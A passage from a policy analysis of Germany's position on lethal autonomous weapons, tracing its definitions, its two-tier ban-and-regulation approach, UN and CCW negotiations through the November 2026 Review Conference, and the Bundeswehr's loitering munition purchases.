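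| Stop Killer Robots | Weapons that people cannot meaningfully control; weapons that target people | Restrictions to secure the control needed to reduce legal and ethical risks |

The German proposal has the same structure as the others and a similar stated purpose. Its ban is the narrowest, so more depends on its second tier, the rules for weapons it does not ban. The narrow ban matters less if those rules are strict and binding, but if they are voluntary, nearly every weapon anyone is likely to build would face no new legal limits.

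The campaigners had some grounds for worry. Acheson reported that at the April 2022 meeting, Germany's partner France supported a proposal by the United States and five other countries for voluntary principles and good practices, and thought states could adopt a code of conduct that year. Most delegations taking part wanted a legally binding instrument. France and Germany's 2017 plan also ended in a code of conduct, though French support for a code in 2022 does not prove that Germany wanted the second tier to be voluntary.

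Article 36 objected to the words "fully" and "partially". It proposed looking at how autonomy works within a weapon: how it identifies targets from sensor data, and how long and over what area it operates. An inspector or a military lawyer could examine these features. "Fully autonomous" is a judgment about the whole weapon, and people use very different criteria to make it. Sauer, in a written statement for the Bundestag, used the term for any weapon that, once activated, goes through the whole process of attacking a target without human control, from finding it to assessing the damage. He noted that the United States and the Red Cross had adopted this understanding. The German government has used the term for a much smaller group of weapons.

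The American definition is especially awkward for Germany. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons expressly includes systems that operators can override, provided the weapon can select and attack targets without further input. The United States, which opposed a treaty, therefore had a wider definition of an autonomous weapon than Germany, which wanted to outlaw them. But a wide definition has few consequences for a government that does not intend to ban what it defines, so Germany had a reason for caution that the United States lacked.

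### Defining the control that people must have

Several researchers thought the argument over degrees of autonomy was a mistake from the start. A 2018 study from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, suggested defining the degree of human influence over weapons instead. The Greens put this to the government in question 21 of their inquiry that year. The government replied that agreement on minimum standards of effective human control was a central element of the discussion in Geneva. The reply was sympathetic to the idea but did not adopt it, and the government continued to describe LAWS by how far they were outside human control.

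Dahlmann and Dickow had also urged the government in 2019 to explain what it meant by human control. By May 2023 Dahlmann had moved to the peace research institute IFSH in Hamburg, and her statement to the Bundestag subcommittee suggests that little had happened since. She wrote that, apart from contributions by the two ministries involved, national guidance for the German position consisted essentially of two sentences in the coalition agreement. By contrast, the United States had issued its directive in 2012 and updated it in 2023, and a French ethics commission had published a full report.

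Dahlmann argued that a rule on autonomous weapons should settle which decisions people must make in which situations, and where help from a machine makes sense, rather than focus on technical specifications, ranges or numbers of drones. In her account, control depends on design as well as orders, because screen layout and the choice of training data affect what an operator can later notice and stop. Arms projects with German participation already included autonomous functions, and the government had largely left companies to decide what role humans would play.

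This approach has two advantages over the German definition. It does not require anyone to decide when a machine becomes "fully" autonomous, and it covers the case that worried Die Linke, in which a person formally approves targets that software has chosen. Çetin and Menninger cite reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved targets suggested by the Lavender system without thoroughly checking them. They accept that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, but want international rules to apply to such systems.

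The drawback is that the required control will vary with the situation. Thirty seconds to cancel an attack may be plenty over open sea but far too little in a town. A treaty would need either long technical rules or a general standard that each army interprets for itself. At the April 2022 meeting, Britain raised a related doubt by asking what feature of a weapon, as opposed to its autonomous function, would make it automatically unlawful. New Zealand answered with the example of the Claymore, an explosive device that the landmine treaty permits only when a person sets it off by command. Its delegates added that computer code can likewise change how an autonomous weapon operates.

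Critics of the military were not the only ones who wanted a clearer German position. A paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which is close to the Christian Democrats, argued that an official national position would strengthen Germany's influence in the CCW and help it develop and buy future systems with its allies. Its premise was that Germany should use the opportunities of autonomous weapons while keeping them under human control.

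### An illustration

To compare the definitions, suppose an operator sends a loitering munition to a set area for 30 minutes. It uses its sensors to search for military vehicles, selects one and dives on it without requiring approval, though the operator can abort the attack.

This weapon would almost certainly not count as LAWS under the German wording. A person chose the area, time limit and kind of target, and can still intervene, so the weapon is not completely beyond human control. Removing the abort function might not change the result, because the area and time limit would remain as some sort of framework.

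The Red Cross, in Çetin and Menninger's paraphrase, counts as autonomous any weapon that can identify, track and attack targets by itself after a human has activated it. The munition fits that description because it attacks unless its operator vetoes the attack. The Red Cross has called for bans only on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and for limits on the others. Under these proposals, a munition that reliably recognises military vehicles would be legal within limits, although someone could argue that it also targets the people who will usually be inside them.

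The two-tier approach would most likely regulate the munition rather than ban it, whichever version states chose. Under the 23 states' text, governments would then have to decide whether 30 minutes is too long, how large the area may be and whether vehicles are an acceptable target. They would also have to ask whether the operator can abort in practice, since jamming could cut the radio link or the drone could strike two seconds after choosing its target.

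Germany and its critics could end up with similar rules for this weapon, provided that the second tier is binding. If the same munition targeted soldiers on foot, the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would ban it, while the German wording would still regulate it because the operator's control has not changed. Yet the government told the Greens in 2018 that it rejected weapons that take the decision to use force against people away from humans. In 2024, Çetin and Menninger asked the government to work out its two-tier position in more detail and to include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

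## UN votes, the call for treaty talks and German drone purchases, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Austria brought the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote, so neither Russia nor the United States has a veto. Germany voted for the Austrian resolution that year and for its successor in 2024. In September 2025 it joined a group of 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on LAWS, as campaigners had been asking it to do for years. By early 2026 it was also buying loitering munitions for its own forces.

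### Votes in New York, a preference for Geneva

The 2023 resolution, A/RES/78/241, mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Before the vote, the German branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that a minority of militarised states, which were investing heavily in autonomous weapons, had so far blocked a legal instrument. Al-Dailami and colleagues quoted this complaint in their April 2024 inquiry for the BSW and mainly blamed the countries of the Global North. That criticism fits the United States reasonably well but Germany badly, since Germany had voted with the majority while Russia and India voted against.

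In question 4, the BSW members then asked whether the government would work for a legally binding agreement within the CCW. In question 5, they asked whether it supported UN Secretary-General António Guterres's aim of reaching an international ban by 2026, and through which initiatives. In question 6, they asked whether it would prefer another forum if the CCW had produced nothing binding by the end of 2024.

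The government answered the BSW's questions about a binding treaty and a ban in document 20/11452. In March 2026, the AfD asked for the main points of the non-binding "best practices" for regulating LAWS, and officials referred it to the answers to questions 4 and 5 in that document, among others. This was an odd reference for a question about voluntary standards.

Germany (2024) stated its position that year more clearly in a working paper submitted to the CCW states in November. The government said it would keep working towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" and towards regulation of weapons with autonomous functions. It called the CCW "uniquely suited" to this. It gave no target date, mentioned no alternative forum and did not use the words "legally binding", although a prohibition would probably have to be binding to be effective.

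German diplomats congratulated "Austria and the co-sponsors" on the 2024 resolution, which suggests that Germany was not a co-sponsor. They also thanked these states for underlining the central role of the Geneva expert group, and said they hoped the talks planned in New York for 2025 would complement its work.

Germany voted with the majority but wanted negotiations to stay in the CCW in Geneva, where a single government could block them. Austria and its supporters did not need German permission to start talks elsewhere, so this was not obstruction in the usual sense. But Germany's insistence on Geneva made that route less attractive, because a treaty made outside the CCW would be worth much more with Germany in it.

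### The statement of the 42 states

Brazil delivered the joint statement in Geneva on 5 September 2025. It concerned the "rolling text", a set of draft elements for an instrument on LAWS that the chair of the expert group revised during the talks. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement as a working paper that November, on behalf of 42 parties to the convention and two observers. The signatories considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW".

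The draft followed the two-tier approach and was meant to keep people responsible and accountable when they use force with such weapons. On the disputed question of control, the 42 states saw growing agreement on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the amount of control required would depend on the situation.

The draft covered far more weapons than the German definition of LAWS. The December version of the Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025) describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A loitering munition that finds and strikes a tank by itself fits this description, though that alone would not make it illegal.

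The statement was a real change for Germany. In 2017 it had called a prohibition premature, and its own proposal ended in a voluntary code of conduct. In 2025 it wanted negotiations on a text that included prohibitions. The 42 states wrote "an instrument" rather than "a treaty", but they noted that the draft followed the example of the convention's existing protocols, which are binding. Leaving the legal form open probably made it easier to collect signatures.

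Germany also did not co-sponsor a weaker alternative. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, eleven states including the United States, Britain, Poland and the Baltic countries submitted draft articles that year based on existing humanitarian law. Germany instead co-sponsored a separate paper with France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and other European countries.

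Campaigners welcomed the joint statement without much enthusiasm. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* presented it as a clear sign that a significant group of states thought negotiations necessary, and criticised Britain for not joining. But the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36 considers such a prohibition critical for protecting civilians, but did not expect it to be added soon. Article 36 also called joining such a statement "a very low level of ask". The remark was directed at Britain, but by the same standard Germany deserves little credit for signing.

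### How the Review Conference ended

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026. According to a UN transcript, its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Lena Rohrbach (2026) described how American and Russian delegates attacked wording that had seemed settled for years. To reach consensus, states removed the references to ethical standards and human rights, and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or deleted passages on applying existing law, such as those on when an army must repeat the legal review of a weapon after a software update.

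Germany had said since 2017 that it wanted rules like the requirement to check targets, but it accepted the report without that requirement, as did every other state in the group.

The CCW's seventh Review Conference in November was to decide the next step. Fersen (2026) reported in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* that in October seven states, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, had proposed a mandate to negotiate. Germany was not among them, nor had it been among the 23 states behind the 2022 text, but its absence again proves little by itself. Citing the newspaper Tagesspiegel, Fersen also wrote that 163 states in the General Assembly had supported the call for an agreement from Geneva. Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed it.

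The conference opened on 16 November with a procedural dispute because Russia wanted to change the rules to stop observers such as the EU from speaking, according to *Killerroboter* (2026), a report by the Swiss weekly WOZ. From Tuesday, delegates therefore discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public. They considered a Peruvian proposal for a new protocol by 2028. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

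The majority then made a series of concessions, which Løvold (2026) traces through the last two days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On Friday the proposal changed from a "framework protocol" to an ordinary protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

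The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward in humanitarian disarmament. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing. The Swiss had reason to be content, since the result partly matched a compromise that their adviser Reto Wollenmann had already been showing colleagues on his phone on the first evening. Under that compromise, states would start negotiating and settle the legal status later. The mandate postpones the question of legal status but does not include the word "negotiate".

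These accounts barely mention Germany. Løvold blames only Russia and the United States for the outcome. Rohrbach, writing on the opening day, counted Germany among the supporters of binding rules. The position Fersen attributes to Germany and France is the familiar two-tier approach with a narrow ban. Since the decisive sessions were closed, German diplomats may have been more helpful or less helpful than these accounts suggest. Still, campaigners had good reason to name any European government that got in the way, and they named other governments, not Germany.

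The result counts more against Germany's choice of forum than against its conduct there. Since 2017 Germany had argued that a weaker text would bring in the major military powers. In 2026 the majority spent a whole night weakening its text, and Russia and the United States still kept a veto over any binding rule. Wollenmann defends the CCW because the United States, China and Russia still work together there, as they do in few other places. That cooperation has some value, but it is a much smaller benefit than Germany had hoped for.

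### The Defence Ministry's reply to the AfD

The coalition government of CDU, CSU and SPD that took office in May 2025 kept its predecessor's policy. It explained this most fully in document 21/5169, its reply to the AfD of 31 March 2026. This time the Defence Ministry provided the answers instead of the Foreign Office.

In question 18, the AfD asked how the two ministries ensured coherence when Germany called for bans in Geneva while helping NATO write technical standards for "exactly these autonomous systems". Officials distinguished between automated, autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. They rejected fully autonomous weapons and said Germany was working internationally for a ban on them and for rules on systems with autonomous functions. They used the word "Verbot" (ban) rather than "Ächtung", which removes some of the old ambiguity. They did not say whether the rules for those other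 systems should be binding.

Officials addressed coherence in one sentence: "Kohärenz wird durch eine enge Arbeitsbeziehung der zuständigen Arbeitseinheiten sichergestellt" (a close working relationship between the responsible units ensures coherence). This describes how two ministries share the work, but not whether their aims are compatible. A better answer would have been that there is no contradiction if Germany wants to ban only fully autonomous weapons and NATO's standards concern weapons under human control. That answer would depend on where the government draws the line between the two.

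Other answers were just as brief. The AfD asked who would be responsible under international law if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilian targets, and whether the law was clear enough. Officials replied that they could assess this only case by case. Asked about drone swarms too large for meaningful human control, they said they saw no danger because the Bundeswehr always complies with the law when it uses AI. They said more about the need for AI-supported weapons, calling their introduction "notwendig" (necessary) for the armed forces. They also said that NATO's deterrence, including with AI-supported loitering munitions, was essential to German security.

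### Buying drones and defining LAWS

The AfD asked its questions after the announcement that the Bundeswehr would buy loitering munitions. The party considered this remarkable after governments had struggled for almost two decades to give the forces any armed drones. It named Helsing and Stark Defence, another German drone maker, as examples of companies whose AI the forces were testing or might use later.

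Critics from the peace movement and the left see such purchases as undercutting the diplomacy. Al-Dailami and colleagues had argued in 2024 that the government's restrictive wording and barely usable definitions allowed more autonomous warfare. They also asked about federal funding for research into autonomous target selection and about companies working on it. The purchases strengthen their argument, because a government that buys weapons close to the line between permitted and prohibited systems has a reason not to move it.

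The government can reply that it never promised to do without drones, and that the ones it buys are under human control by its own definition. In the 2025 joint statement, it also called for negotiations on a text whose restrictions would cover many of those drones, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to protect its purchases.

The strongest support for the critics comes from the Defence Ministry (BMVg) itself. The BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is its concept for the use of AI, in force since 9 April 2026. In a footnote, the ministry gives a definition of LAWS that it has coordinated with the Foreign Office. To count, a weapon must:

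- serve primarily to use lethal force against people alone;
- perceive its surroundings and its own internal state without any human influence or control;
- assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, again without any human influence or control.

This is narrower than anything German governments had put in their coalition agreements. A drone built to hunt tanks fails the first condition, however independently it works. A drone that hunts soldiers fails the last one if its software stays the same between missions, although its effect on the soldiers would be much the same. Launching a weapon also arguably counts as human influence.

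Five months after the concept took effect, Germany joined the consensus in Geneva on a description of LAWS that requires neither learning nor human targets. The German government therefore uses the term LAWS for two very different groups of weapons. Under the ministry's definition, an "instrument on LAWS" would apply to almost nothing. Diplomats evidently use a broader one, since they also want rules for weapons with autonomous functions. A member of parliament who hears that the Bundeswehr has no plans for LAWS should ask which definition the minister is using.

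The concept explains human control much better. Dahlmann had complained in 2019 and again in 2023 that Germany did not say what it meant by the term. The ministry now lists measures that Germany and France want all CCW states to adopt. Under these measures, people must have suitable training, understand how the weapon works and what effects it has, and be able to monitor its reliability. They must set precise limits for each mission, including its aim, types of target, duration and area. Lawyers must review the weapon, and humans remain responsible for its use and for any violations of humanitarian law. The limits on target, time and area are close to those that the 23 states proposed in 2022 without Germany.

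The ministry also distinguishes human control from human interaction. It says people should take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon strictly requires this. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. This is sensible, and few campaigners would demand a human decision for every missile a ship shoots down, but it also means that the ministry could regard a drone as under human control even if nobody intervened after the launch.

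### The complaint that Germany is too cautious

The AfD, by contrast, thought Germany paid too much attention to ethics and too little to countering hostile AI. In the introduction to its questions, it called the German position contradictory because the government wanted to lead on ethical standards while recognising that it must not fall behind Russia and China. It described significant human control as a "dogma" and also criticised bureaucracy, data protection and university rules against military research.

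The AfD describes nearly the same contradiction as the BSW, but it would loosen the ethics, while the BSW would restrict the weapons. "Dogma" is not a convincing description of the ministry's planning. The BMVg tells its staff that their guiding aim is to enable responsible use of AI and not to restrict or delay it substantially. It warns that German troops may face enemies who let machines decide whether to attack. It also wants to review its ethical principles regularly and change them where necessary, partly so that the forces can face opponents who do not share German values. Peace groups have more reason to worry about such changes than the AfD has to complain about too much ethics.

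The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung had better grounds for its criticism that Germany lacked an official national position and so had less influence. The three categories and the list of control measures partly address this criticism, but there is still no technical test for telling the categories apart.

### What campaigners want now

Four days before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) that civilians would remain without protection if states did not act decisively. DFG-VK and the German section of WILPF are still waiting for the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Çetin and Menninger demanded in 2024. Neither the text of the 42 states nor the mandate of November 2026 includes this ban.

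After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules outside the CCW. But Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out in August that the convention itself also offers a way around the veto. Under Article 8, any party can propose to the UN Secretary-General that states negotiate a protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the other parties for their views and, if a majority agree (at least 65 of the 128 parties), must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. The participants would still have to settle how to make decisions, and Russia and the United States could stay away or refuse to join any resulting protocol.

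The Article 8 option is awkward for Germany because Germany has resisted moving the talks out of Geneva on the ground that the CCW is uniquely suited to the task, and Article 8 is part of the CCW. With 98 states in favour of binding rules, a majority looks achievable. If someone makes the proposal, the German government will have to say whether it defended the CCW because it valued the convention or because it wanted to keep the veto.
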